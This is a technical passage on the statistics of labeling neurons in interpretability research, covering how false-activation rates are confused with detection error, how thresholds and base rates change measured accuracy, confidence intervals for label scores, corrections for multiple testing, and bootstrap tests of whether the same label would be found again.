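They ran both groups through the network and recorded what share of each activated the neuron. The share for target images is P(active | concept), which they call recall and Oikarinen and colleagues call precision. The share for non-target images is the false-activation rate, P(active | no concept), which is the error margin.

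They repeated the count at four thresholds. An image exceeds the lowest threshold if it activates the neuron at all, and the others if it activates the neuron to more than 20%, 40% or 60% of its maximum. The researchers kept the labels for which more than 80% of target images exceeded the lowest threshold. Here are three of them:

| Label | Neuron | Target images above 0 | Non-target images above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
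|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| cross_walk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| central_reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

Nearly every image activates neuron 43 a little, but few images without a central reservation activate it strongly, so the measured accuracy depends as much on the threshold as on the label.

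### Choosing a threshold

The 2024 paper gives no reason for the four thresholds. In the 2026 journal article, Dalal and colleagues call them a "best guess" at balancing sensitivity and specificity and say future work may refine them.

The tables don't contain enough information to choose between the thresholds, because they give the share of target images that activate each neuron only for the lowest threshold. Raising a threshold removes correct activations as well as false ones. At 60% of the maximum, only 0.8% of non-target images activate the buffet neuron, but we can't tell whether 80% of buffet images still activate it or only 5%.

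A threshold defined as a percentage of the maximum activation also depends on a single image. If the highest activation is 10, the 20% threshold is 2. One new image with an activation of 12.5 raises the threshold to 2.5, although the neuron hasn't changed. The researchers don't say which images the maximum came from, so anyone reusing a margin can't be sure of applying the same threshold. Publishing the threshold as an activation value would solve this.

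How much a higher threshold helps depends on the neuron. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the labeling experiment with another image collection, SUN2012, and another network, InceptionV3. It again confirmed a label only if at least 80% of target images activated the neuron, and 32 of 64 neurons met that requirement. The study seems to have counted any activation above zero, and each of the 32 neurons was also activated by between 23% and 78% of non-target images. If 1% of images showed the concept in a neuron's label, fewer than 4% of the images that activated the neuron would show it.

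Sen Sarma and colleagues also report how strongly a separate set of images activated each neuron. All the target images activated one neuron labeled "snowy_mountain", with a median activation of 4.53. About 40% of the other images activated it too, but their median was zero, so a higher threshold should remove many of the false activations and keep most of the target images. The neuron labeled "cars" had an average activation of 1.66 on car images and 1.59 on the others, so a higher threshold would probably remove car images about as fast as the others.

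A tester can see this trade-off by recording, at each threshold, the share of bridge images the unit misses and the share of its detections that are wrong. Suppose 60 of the 100 bridge images and 40 of the 9,900 others activate the bridge unit above 5. Raising the threshold from 0 to 5 then increases the number of missed bridges from 20 to 40 but reduces the share of wrong detections from 84% to 40%. A user who wants fewer wrong pictures would choose 5, and one who wants to find more bridges would choose 0.

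### Why a 12.4% margin doesn't mean 12.4% of detections are wrong

Dalal and colleagues use the buffet neuron as an example to explain the margin. They say that if an image activates the neuron above the 20% threshold, the network has detected a buffet, and that this detection is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases".

This confuses two conditional probabilities. The 12.4% is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron, P(active | no concept). The share of activations that are wrong is P(no concept | active), which also depends on how common buffets are. The two can differ widely. For example, the bridge unit has an error margin of 4.2%, but 84% of its activations are wrong.

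Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 would exceed the 20% threshold. Only 83.6% of buffet images activated the neuron at all, so at most about 84 of the 100 could exceed it. At least about 94% of the detections would therefore be wrong.

Write p for P(active | concept), q for the false-activation rate and b for the base rate, as before. By Bayes' rule,

P(no concept | active) = q(1 − b) / (pb + q(1 − b)).

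The researchers' reading is correct only if this equals q, which requires

b = (1 − q) / (1 − q + p).

For the buffet neuron, b is 47% (0.876/(0.876 + 1)) if every buffet image exceeds the threshold, and 51% if 83.6% do. The 12.4% figure is therefore right only for a collection in which about half of the images show a buffet. The next table assumes that 83.6% of buffet images exceed the 20% threshold. This assumption is generous, so the real shares of wrong detections could be higher.

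| Images that show a buffet | Detections that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 99% |
| 1 in 100 | at least 94% |
| 1 in 10 | at least 57% |
| 1 in 2 | at least 13% |

The 1% base rate is an assumption, but the researchers' own data lead to a similar conclusion. They also measured the neuron's false activations on 1,050 ADE20K images that paid workers had re-annotated. Their percentages for "buffet" are possible only if 887 of those images counted as non-target, so at most 163 (16%) showed a buffet. The neuron's activation exceeded the 20% threshold on 229 of the 887 non-target images. Even if it also did so on all 163 others, 229 of the 392 detections (58%) were wrong.

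In the journal version, Dalal and colleagues repeat the mistaken inference with the same numbers, and add that the margin lets people estimate how likely an image is to contain the concept. They also claim that their method achieves high precision, by which they mean P(concept | active). They don't report that probability for any label, and for most of their labels it would be low unless the concept were common.

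The mistake also affects people who use their software. In *ConceptLens*, Dalal and Hitzler (2024) describe a tool that shows the concepts its neurons detect in an image the user uploads, each with its error margin. They tell users that a lower percentage means higher confidence, so a user who sees "buffet" with a margin of 12% will naturally think the tool is 88% sure. *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the same method by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, also presents the margin as a measure of confidence.

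Ranking detections by their margins can even put the less reliable ones first. Suppose two neurons each activate on 80% of the images that show their concept. The first has a 5% margin and its concept appears in 1% of images, so about 14% of its detections are correct. The second has a 20% margin and its concept appears in 30% of images, so about 63% of its detections are correct. ConceptLens would show more confidence in the first neuron's detections.

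A false-activation rate is still useful for comparing thresholds for one label or working out how much evidence an activation provides. An activation multiplies the odds that the concept is present by p/q. For the buffet neuron at the lowest threshold, this is 0.836/0.327, or about 2.6, so an activation would raise a 1% chance of a buffet to only 2.5%.

### The check on ADE20K

The researchers used the re-annotated ADE20K images to test whether the margins hold on new data. They predicted that the false-activation rates would be no higher on these images than on the Google images. They checked this prediction for 33 concepts at four thresholds, making 132 comparisons.

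They ran a Mann–Whitney U test on each comparison, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike. They called a concept confirmed at a threshold if the p-value was below 0.05, and took this to mean that the rate was lower on ADE20K.

"Buffet" fails this check at every threshold. Its false-activation rates were 40.1%, 25.8%, 9.5% and 1.8% on ADE20K, compared with 32.7%, 12.4%, 3.7% and 0.8% on the Google images. At the 20% threshold used in the explanation, the ADE20K rate was more than double the supposed maximum of 12.4%. The buffet margins are an exception to Dalal and colleagues' argument in the journal article that the margins held up despite differences between the datasets.

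The other concepts give a mixed picture. The last two columns of this table come from comparing the published rates.

| Threshold | Concepts confirmed, out of 33 | Confirmed despite a higher rate on ADE20K | All concepts with a higher rate on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Above 20% | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Above 40% | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| Above 60% | 23 | 11 | 18 |

As the threshold rises, the researchers confirm more concepts, but the margins predict the ADE20K rates less accurately. They confirmed the most concepts at the 60% threshold, where the rate was higher on ADE20K for more than half of the concepts.

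Of the 72 confirmations, 21 are for concepts whose rate was higher on ADE20K, the opposite of the prediction. At the 40% threshold, for example, the crosswalk neuron's rate rose from 1.5% on the Google images to 9.8% on ADE20K, but the concept still counts as confirmed. The researchers don't explain which values they entered into the tests. If they had tested whether a larger share of Google images exceeded the threshold, these 21 results would have been impossible. They may have compared activation strengths instead, or used a test that counts a difference in either direction. In either case, a "confirmed" result doesn't show that the margin held.

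The test also counts perfect agreement between datasets as a failure. The neuron labeled "slope" exceeded the 20% threshold on 30.0% of non-target images in both datasets. Someone relying on the margin would hope for identical rates, but the researchers couldn't confirm the concept because the rates did not differ.

They then ran the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two datasets across a whole set of concepts, but they included only the concepts that had passed the first test. This is like flipping 33 fair coins ten times each, keeping the ones that landed mostly heads, and then testing whether the kept coins favour heads. At the lowest threshold, all 13 remaining concepts had lower rates on ADE20K, which gives a p-value of 0.000122 (1/2¹³), the smallest the test can give for 13 concepts. This p-value reflects how the researchers chose the concepts at least as much as any difference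 between the datasets.

Even with this selection, the second test didn't reach significance at the 60% threshold. The detailed results give a p-value of 0.058, although the main text and the summary table report a significant difference. The researchers also combined the confirmed concepts from all four thresholds, counting many concepts several times, and obtained a p-value of about 0.0000006. This result has the same selection problem.

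Running 132 tests at once is a smaller problem. If the datasets didn't differ, about seven tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, 58 of the 72 confirmations would remain significant. However, the comparisons provide much less evidence than 132 separate experiments would, because they overlap heavily. The same images appear at all four thresholds, and three of the 33 concepts belong to neuron 29.

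Judging by the published rates alone, most of the error margins at the two lower thresholds were cautious, since 28 of the 33 concepts had lower false-activation rates on ADE20K than on the Google images. At the two higher thresholds, a margin was about as likely to be too low as too high.

One reason is that a false-activation rate depends on what the non-target images show. Many of the Google images without a crosswalk came from searches for bathroom and kitchen objects, which probably rarely activate a crosswalk neuron strongly. A collection with more street scenes would activate it more often. ADE20K also supplied the network's training images, which may explain why its non-target images produced more of the strongest activations. The earlier calculations varied the base rate but held q fixed, while in practice both can change from one collection to another.

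### Requiring several neurons to be active

Dalal and colleagues expect single neurons to have many false activations, because networks often spread information over several neurons. They therefore also tested groups of neurons, counting a detection only when every neuron in the group exceeded the threshold. Sixty-four neurons have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, too many to test, so the researchers grouped only neurons with related labels.

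Four neurons had labels related to "skyscraper". The table gives the results at the lowest threshold and the share of detections that would be correct, P(concept | active), if 1% of images showed a skyscraper.

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper images | Other images | Correct detections at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 1.4% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 2.0% |
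| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.2% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 5.9% |

In a set of 10,000 images, 100 of which show skyscrapers, neuron 54 would be active on 99 of the skyscraper images and about 6,970 others. All four neurons would be active together on 81 skyscraper images and about 1,300 others. Requiring all four to be active therefore removes about four fifths of the false activations, but 94% of the detections are still wrong. It also misses 19 skyscraper images instead of one, mostly because of neuron 26.

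Each neuron added to a group provides less evidence than you would expect from its own error rate, because the neurons tend to make mistakes on the same images. If their mistakes were unrelated, neurons 22, 54 and 63 would all be active on about 20% of the other images (0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516), but the measured figure is 29.1%.

Comparisons between groups and single neurons are only approximate. Neurons 54 and 63 were both active on 96.1% of skyscraper images, but neuron 63 was active on only 94.4%. A pair can't be active on more images than one of its members, so the two figures must come from different images. Some of the "other" images probably also show skyscrapers, since a search for "building" would return some. On the re-annotated ADE20K images, all four neurons were active together on only 3.0% of images without a skyscraper. If they still detect 80.6% of skyscrapers, and 1% of images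 show one, 21% of their detections would be correct.

Raising the threshold for the whole group reduces false activations much further. With a threshold of 20% of each neuron's maximum, all four neurons were active on 0.87% of the other Google images. At a 1% base rate, up to 48% of detections could be correct, but only if the group still detected 80.6% of skyscrapers. The researchers don't report how many skyscrapers it detected at this threshold.

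Such low rates are also hard to measure. At the 40% threshold, the group's false-activation rate was 0.015% on the Google images and 0.23% on ADE20K, about 15 times as high. But the ADE20K figure comes from two of 864 images, so one or two unusual photographs could account for much of the gap.

A tester who tries many groups of neurons should choose one using some images and measure its rates on others. Four neurons can form 11 groups of two or more, and the group that looks best usually does so partly by chance. The networks contain many groups that could be tried. For example, Sen Sarma and colleagues gave six neurons the label "snowy_mountain", but tested each one separately.

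### How to state an error margin

To calculate how often a detection is wrong, a tester needs P(active | concept) and the false-activation rate, both at the same threshold, and the concept's base rate in the images people will use the label on. The following procedure provides all three.

1. Collect a random sample of the images on which people will use the label, and have people annotate part of it for the concept. This gives the base rate. If the concept is rare, use the weighted sampling described in the previous section.
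2. Choose a threshold, or a group of neurons, on one set of annotated images. Record the threshold as an activation value.
3. On a different set, measure what share of images with the concept and what share without it exceed the threshold. The images without the concept should come from the same source as those in step 1.
4. Calculate P(no concept | active) with Bayes' rule and call this the error margin. Report the base rate and the two shares with it, so that others can recalculate the margin for their own images.
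5. Check the result by drawing a random sample of images that exceed the threshold and counting how many don't show the concept.

The last step measures the error margin directly, so a tester interested in only one collection could skip the other steps once the threshold is fixed. For the bridge unit at a threshold of 0, people would check a sample of the 500 active images and find no bridge in about 84% of them. This takes little work, but it doesn't measure how many bridges the unit misses, and the result applies only to that collection.

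A test of the margin on a second dataset should include every concept and check whether the error rate exceeds the stated limit. That limit can't be the rate measured on the first sample, because a second sample of similar size from the same source would have a higher rate about half the time. A claim of "at most" therefore needs the upper end of a confidence interval, which the next section explains how to calculate. A single margin also averages over weak and strong activations, and a later section gives a separate probability for each level.

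For the bridge unit with a threshold of 5, the full statement would be: "This unit exceeds 5 on 60% of images with a bridge and 0.4% of images without one. About 40% of detections are wrong if one image in 100 shows a bridge, and about 87% are wrong if one in 1,000 does."

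## Confidence intervals for a label's score

The bridge label has a precision, P(active | concept), of 0.80 because 80 of 100 bridge images activated the unit. Another 10,000 images from the same source would show different bridges and give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval is a range that accounts for this variation. If a tester drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that actually contain it is called the method's coverage.

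This section starts with labels that someone fixed before looking at the data, because their confidence intervals are the easiest to calculate. Labels chosen by searching among many candidates need more care.

### The Wilson interval

Precision, recall and the false-activation rate are all proportions, k inputs out of n. The textbook interval for a proportion p̂ = k/n, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

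where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It estimates the spread of possible results from the observed proportion. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, instead considers every possible true value p. It keeps those for which the observed proportion lies within z√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving for the lowest and highest values that pass gives

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

For the bridge label's precision, the interval is (81.92 ± 8.07)/103.84, or 0.71 to 0.87. The n in the formula is the score's denominator, which is 100 for precision and 500 for recall, P(concept | active).

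The last two rows of the table are harder cases. One is the group of four skyscraper neurons from the previous section, which were all active on two of 864 images without a skyscraper. The other is an invented dataset with only ten bridges, all of which activate the unit.

| Score | Count | Estimate | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
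| Recall | 80 of 500 | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| False-activation rate | 420 of 9,900 | 4.2% | 3.8% to 4.6% | 3.9% to 4.7% |
| False-activation rate, skyscraper group | 2 of 864 | 0.23% | −0.09% to 0.55% | 0.06% to 0.84% |
| Precision, ten bridges | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

The two methods agree in the first three rows. In the fourth, the Wald interval includes negative rates, which are impossible, and in the fifth it has zero width, which would mean certainty after ten images. The Wilson interval avoids both faults because, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, its centre is shifted from the observed proportion. The centre lies a little closer to one half, as if the tester had seen about two more successes and two more failures.

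A larger sample doesn't reliably make the Wald interval more accurate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its exact coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, which is realistic for false activations. Coverage reaches 94.5% at 591 trials but drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because about 15% of samples have exactly one success, and the upper end of their interval moves from just above 0.5% to just below it, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified version of Wilson's.

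Simulations in Anglin (2026), *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, support much the same advice. For high proportions and fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less, while the coverage of the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals stayed close to 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but the interval is somewhat wider.

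An "at most" claim, like the error margins in the previous section, needs only the upper end of the interval. Replacing 1.96 with 1.645 puts the whole 5% risk on that side and gives an upper limit of 4.6% for the bridge unit's false-activation rate. If none of n images activates the unit, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so the rate could still be 3% after a test on 100 images with no activations.

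The same formulas can be used to calculate how much data to collect. By Anglin's figures, estimating a proportion of about 0.80 to within 0.05 takes 245 cases, and estimating it to within 0.10 takes 61. For the bridge label's precision, each case is an image of a bridge, so if 1% of images show bridges, estimating it to within 0.05 would take about 24,500 random images.

### Bootstrapping F1 and correlation

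No such formula applies directly to F1 or correlation, but a tester can use the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw 10,000 images at random from the 10,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on this new set.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results.
4. Drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

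For the bridge label, this gives an F1 of 0.27 (interval about 0.22 to 0.31) and a correlation of 0.35 (interval about 0.30 to 0.39).

The bootstrap has the same weakness as the Wald interval when counts are small. If all ten bridges in a dataset activate the unit, they also activate it in every resample, and the interval for precision is again 1.00 to 1.00. Anglin tested F1 intervals on simulated data in which 10% of cases were positive. With samples of 30 to 100, coverage rarely reached 90%, and with 100 to 300 it was still often below 95%. Adding one invented case to each of the four cells of the table before resampling brought coverage to about 95% almost everywhere. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100.

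Using intersection over union (IoU), which is a proportion, avoids the problem for F1. The bridge label's IoU is 80/520, with a Wilson interval of 0.125 to 0.187. Converting both ends to F1 gives an interval of 0.22 to 0.32. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) recommends intervals based on Wilson's method for test sets of 100 or fewer examples.

All these methods assume that inputs are independent, and tokens from the same passage or frames from the same video are not. Suppose the 500 activations are tokens from 100 passages, five from each, and the correlation between results within a passage is 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then larger by a factor of

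1 + 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 2.2,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. The 500 tokens are worth only 500/2.2, or about 227, independent ones, and the interval for a recall of 0.16 widens to 0.12 to 0.21. A tester using the bootstrap should draw whole passages, and then tokens within each drawn passage. In Anglin's simulation with 20 groups of about 30 texts, this two-stage version covered the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for drawing groups alone. Both versions included the invented cases.

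If the tester checked some images more often than others, as in importance sampling, they should compute each resample's score using the images' original weights.

### The best of many labels

Labeling methods usually score hundreds or thousands of candidate labels and keep the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because a label can score highest by being accurate, by fitting this dataset by chance, or both.

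Suppose a unit is active on a random 5% of images, and a tester measures its precision for 1,000 unrelated candidate concepts, using ten images of each. About 11 or 12 concepts will score 0.30 or more. If the concepts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will score 0.40 or more. The Wilson interval for four out of ten is 0.17 to 0.69, which excludes the true value of 0.05. The formula is correct for a concept chosen in advance, but here the tester chose the concept because it scored highest out of 1,000.

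The usual remedy is to choose the label on one set of images and measure its score on another. Because the label is fixed before the second set is used, the ordinary Wilson interval applies however large the search was, but the score is measured on a smaller sample. If each half of the bridge dataset contains 50 bridges and 40 of the held-out ones activate the unit, the interval for precision is 0.67 to 0.89. A tester who rejects a label because of its held-out score and chooses another needs new held-out images, since the old ones have now influenced the choice.

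### A margin that covers every candidate

The alternative is to use all the data for both purposes, with a margin wide enough to hold for every candidate at once. Yan and colleagues derive such a margin in two steps.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent yes-or-no results can stray from its true value:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ r) ≤ 2e^(−2nr²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of error, and solving for r gives the margin for one label:

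r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The second step is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of |C| candidates has a risk of at most δ/|C|, the total risk is at most δ, so the margin for all of them is

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n).

Whichever candidate wins, its true score lies within r of its measured score with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives the margins for 10,000 images and 95% confidence.

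| Score | Inputs that count (n) | One label fixed in advance | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 images | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Recall | 500 active images | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 100 concept images | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 10 concept images | 0.43 | 0.73 |

If "bridge" had won a search among 1,000 labels, we could say that its recall is between 0.06 and 0.26 and its precision is at least 0.57. With only ten bridges, the margin for recall would be 0.73, and we would learn almost nothing about the label's recall.

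Yan and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", which matters when checking these figures against their paper. Their summary of the formulas also defines the quantities under the square root as fractions of the dataset, but the formula needs counts, which their appendix gives. Using 0.01 instead of 100 gives a margin of 23 for a score that can't exceed 1.

The winning label's true score is at most 2r below the best candidate's, because its measured score is at least as high and each measurement is off by at most r. This guarantee is useful for accuracy, where 2r is about 0.05. For precision with 100 images per concept, 2r is 0.46, so the winner could be much worse than the best label. Candidates also differ in how many images show them, so in a search by precision, the rarest concepts have the widest margins and are the most likely to win by luck.

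The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding candidates widens it only slightly. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 candidates raises the precision margin from 0.23 to 0.26. The theorem requires a finite list of candidates. Labels that a language model writes freely can meet this requirement if every possible string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is counted as a candidate, which gives a recall margin of 0.33. That margin is valid but too wide for most purposes, so held-out data is the better choice for free-form labels.

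The margins are also wider than they need to be. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the observed proportion, and even for a single label its margin is 0.14, while the Wilson interval extends about 0.08 either side of its centre. The union bound ignores overlap between candidates such as "dog" and "animal", a limitation Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Wilson intervals with a risk of 0.05/1,000 per label (z = 4.06) are 0.60 to 0.91 for precision and 0.10 to 0.24 for recall. The normal approximation is less reliable when the risk is this small, so a tester who needs a guarantee should use Clopper–Pearson intervals with the same risk.

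### Simulations with common and rare concepts

Yan and colleagues tested how quickly different scores converge as the dataset grows by drawing 1,000 artificial datasets at each of several sizes. They recorded the 95th percentile of the error. The unit was active on about 5% of inputs in both of their settings.

In the first case, 5% of inputs also showed the concept, and 3% did both. Accuracy settled fastest, followed by inverse AUC. Precision, recall and IoU settled more slowly, at about the same rate as each other.

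The second setting used the rare concept from the first section, present in one input in a thousand. AUC and precision became much less certain than recall and IoU, because 10,000 inputs would include only about ten with the concept but 500 that activate the unit.

When a concept is rare, Yan and colleagues suggest switching to a score that settles faster, but this advice needs care. Accuracy settles fastest in both settings, yet it is nearly useless for rare concepts even when its interval is narrow. Recall looks steady in the second setting partly because its true value is only 0.018. With 10,000 inputs, its typical error would be about 0.006, a third of its value. The typical error of precision would be about 0.09, a tenth of its true value of 0.90, so precision is better measured in relative terms.

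Another simulation tested the choice among 1,000 candidate concepts, with frequencies from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The gap between the chosen concept's true score and the best candidate's shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts, so four times as much data cuts the gap by about half. The researchers have no formula for the margin for correlation, the area under the precision-recall curve or the mean activation difference, but in simulations the errors in these scores shrank at about the same rate.

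### Significance tests

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, one of the five methods in the earlier comparison. INVERT chooses a label by inverse AUC, then tests whether the match could be due to chance. The test takes little extra computation because inverse AUC is a rescaled version of the statistic in the Mann–Whitney U test. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while every label from INVERT had a p-value below 0.005.

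A small p-value shows only that the unit's activations have some connection with the concept, which may be very weak. The bridge label's inverse AUC of 0.88 is about 35 standard errors above the 0.50 expected by chance, but the label's recall is only 0.16. With a million images, 10,000 of them showing bridges, an inverse AUC of 0.506 would be significant.

Bykov and colleagues' results show that a label with a high AUC can still fit poorly. In one layer of a network trained to recognise places, INVERT's single-concept labels had an average AUC of 0.88 and an average IoU of 0.0007. Part of this gap arises because IoU here compares areas within images, so a label scores low if the neuron responds to the right image in the wrong place. When INVERT could combine two concepts with AND, OR or NOT, the average AUC rose to nearly 1.00, but IoU rose only to 0.002. This is probably because some combinations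 fit very few images. If a combination fits only one image, and that image activates the neuron most strongly, its AUC is 1. To guard against this, INVERT can require a label to fit a minimum share of images.

A significance test also can't distinguish a right label from a nearly right one. On final-layer neurons with known functions, INVERT found the correct ImageNet class for 73% to 87% of neurons, depending on the network. Many of its wrong answers were probably related classes, and a goldfinch neuron labeled as another small bird would easily pass the test.

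The significance test must also account for the search. INVERT searched 1,473 single concepts from ImageNet, and Bykov and colleagues tested the winners at the standard 0.05 level. If a unit were unrelated to every concept, about 74 concepts would still pass, and the winner would almost certainly be among them. The Bonferroni correction lowers the required p-value to 0.05/1,473, or 0.000034. Searching combinations requires an even stricter threshold, because each extra concept in the formula adds 17,676 candidates when INVERT keeps the best three at every step. Testing the winner once on held-out images removes the need to correct for the search.

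A tester who labels 1,000 units must also correct for multiple tests across units, with one test per unit. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of accepting even one false label, which is stricter than most people need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted labels. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts the labels up to and including that one. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted labels then have no connection with their unit. The rest may still be poor labels. To select good ones, the tester can set a minimum useful score, such as a recall of 0.50, and accept only labels whose whole interval lies above it.

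### One unit and the average over many

Papers often report a mean score over many units with a small error, which describes the mean and gives little information about any particular label. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five labeling methods, and the best method's labels had an average correlation of 0.178 on 100 neurons of one network, with a standard error of 0.011. A 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.16 to 0.20. If the standard error reflects the spread across neurons, the scores of single labels had a standard deviation of 0.011 × √100, or 0.11, so a randomly chosen neuron's label could easily score 0.05 or 0.30.

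An average may not describe any individual unit. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each from a different random starting point, and measured how often each feature of one autoencoder had a close match in the other 95. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. An interval for each feature is more informative than the average, and is easy to calculate from the 95 runs. A feature that reappeared every time has a Wilson interval of 0.96 to 1.00. These figures describe how often features reappear, and the next section covers whether their labels would stay the same.

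Scoring all the units on the same images also introduces an error that their scores share. If the dataset happens to contain unusual bridges, every label that involves bridges will score too high or too low together, and averaging over more units won't cancel this out. An interval based only on the spread between units is therefore too narrow for the average score on new images. Resampling both the units and the images accounts for both sources of variation.

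### Errors that no interval includes

Every interval so far assumes the annotations are correct. In an earlier example, an image-text model mislabeled cranes and pylons as bridges, so it marked 274 of the 500 active images as bridges. The Wilson interval for recall is 0.50 to 0.59, but the true recall is 0.16.

High agreement between a model judge and people doesn't remove the danger. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many numeric measures of agreement the risk peaks when agreement is "almost perfect". The remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of human annotations to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it:

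corrected score = judge's average on all inputs + average of (human − judge) on the checked inputs.

If people check 100 of the 500 active images, they should find that the model's rate is about 0.39 too high. Correcting for this lowers the recall from 0.55 to 0.16, and the interval must include the uncertainty in the correction. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Here the squared correlation is about 0.12, so the tester would do better to use the human ratings alone. If people find 16 bridges among the 100 images, those ratings give an interval of 0.10 to 0.24.

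An interval also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. At the 20% threshold, the buffet neuron's false-activation rate was 12.4% on the Google images and 25.8% on ADE20K. The Wilson interval for the ADE20K rate is 23% to 29%, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

If only the base rate changes, the tester can recalculate the interval for recall with Bayes' rule. This requires 97.5% intervals for precision and the false-activation rate, so that both contain their true values at least 95% of the time. If one image in a thousand shows a bridge, the endpoints of these intervals give a recall of 0.015 to 0.022. If the bridges or the other images look different, the tester has to annotate a new sample.

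## Testing whether the same label would be found again

We can't tell from an interval for a label's score whether another dataset would have produced the same label. Suppose most of the bridges in the 10,000 images cross water, so "river" fits the unit almost as well as "bridge". One hundred images show a river, 78 of these activate the unit, and 60 of the 78 also show a bridge. The intersection over union (IoU) is 80/520 = 0.154 for "bridge" and 78/522 = 0.149 for "river".

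We know the score of "bridge" fairly well, since its Wilson interval is 0.125 to 0.187. But the choice between the labels depends mostly on the 38 active images that fit only one of them, 20 for "bridge" and 18 for "river". In a new sample of 10,000 images, chance would typically change the difference between those counts by about six, and the difference is only two. If the true proportions match this sample, "river" would score higher on about 36% of new datasets of that size, and on about 12% if each had 100,000 images.

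### Voting over resampled datasets

Yan and colleagues measure this instability with the bootstrap. Their algorithm, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labeling method:

1. Draw inputs at random from the probing dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one.
2. Run the labeling method on the new dataset and record the label it chooses.
3. Repeat this K times and count the votes for each label.
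4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a prediction set until they have at least t votes between them.

A prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the best one with a stated probability. Here is an invented result for the bridge unit, with K = 100 and t = 95:

| Label | Votes | Running total | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 58 | 58 | yes |
| river | 33 | 91 | yes |
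| pier | 5 | 96 | yes |
| crane | 4 | 100 | no |

The result is the set "bridge, river, pier". Two resamples would produce the same label only about 45% of the time (0.58² + 0.33² + 0.05² + 0.04²), so anyone who publishes "bridge" as the label should also mention "river".

### The coverage bound

Yan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set S contains the right label, c\*. They assume that c\* is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by at least a fixed gap, Δ.

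A single run must pick c\* if every measured score is within Δ/2 of its true value, because the errors in two scores can't add up to more than Δ. The previous section gave a margin r that covers all candidates at once with a chosen risk of error. Setting r to Δ/2 and solving for that risk gives p, an upper bound on the probability that one run picks a wrong label.

Now consider the votes. Write k(S) for the number of votes that went to labels in the set, 96 in the example. If c\* is outside the set, it has at most K − k(S) votes, here four, so at least k(S) runs must have picked a wrong label. If the runs are independent, the number of wrong runs follows a binomial distribution, and

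P(c\* in S) ≥ Σ C(K, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(K − i), summed from i = 0 to k(S) − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. Because k(S) depends on the votes, a tester who wants a guarantee before starting should replace it with t.

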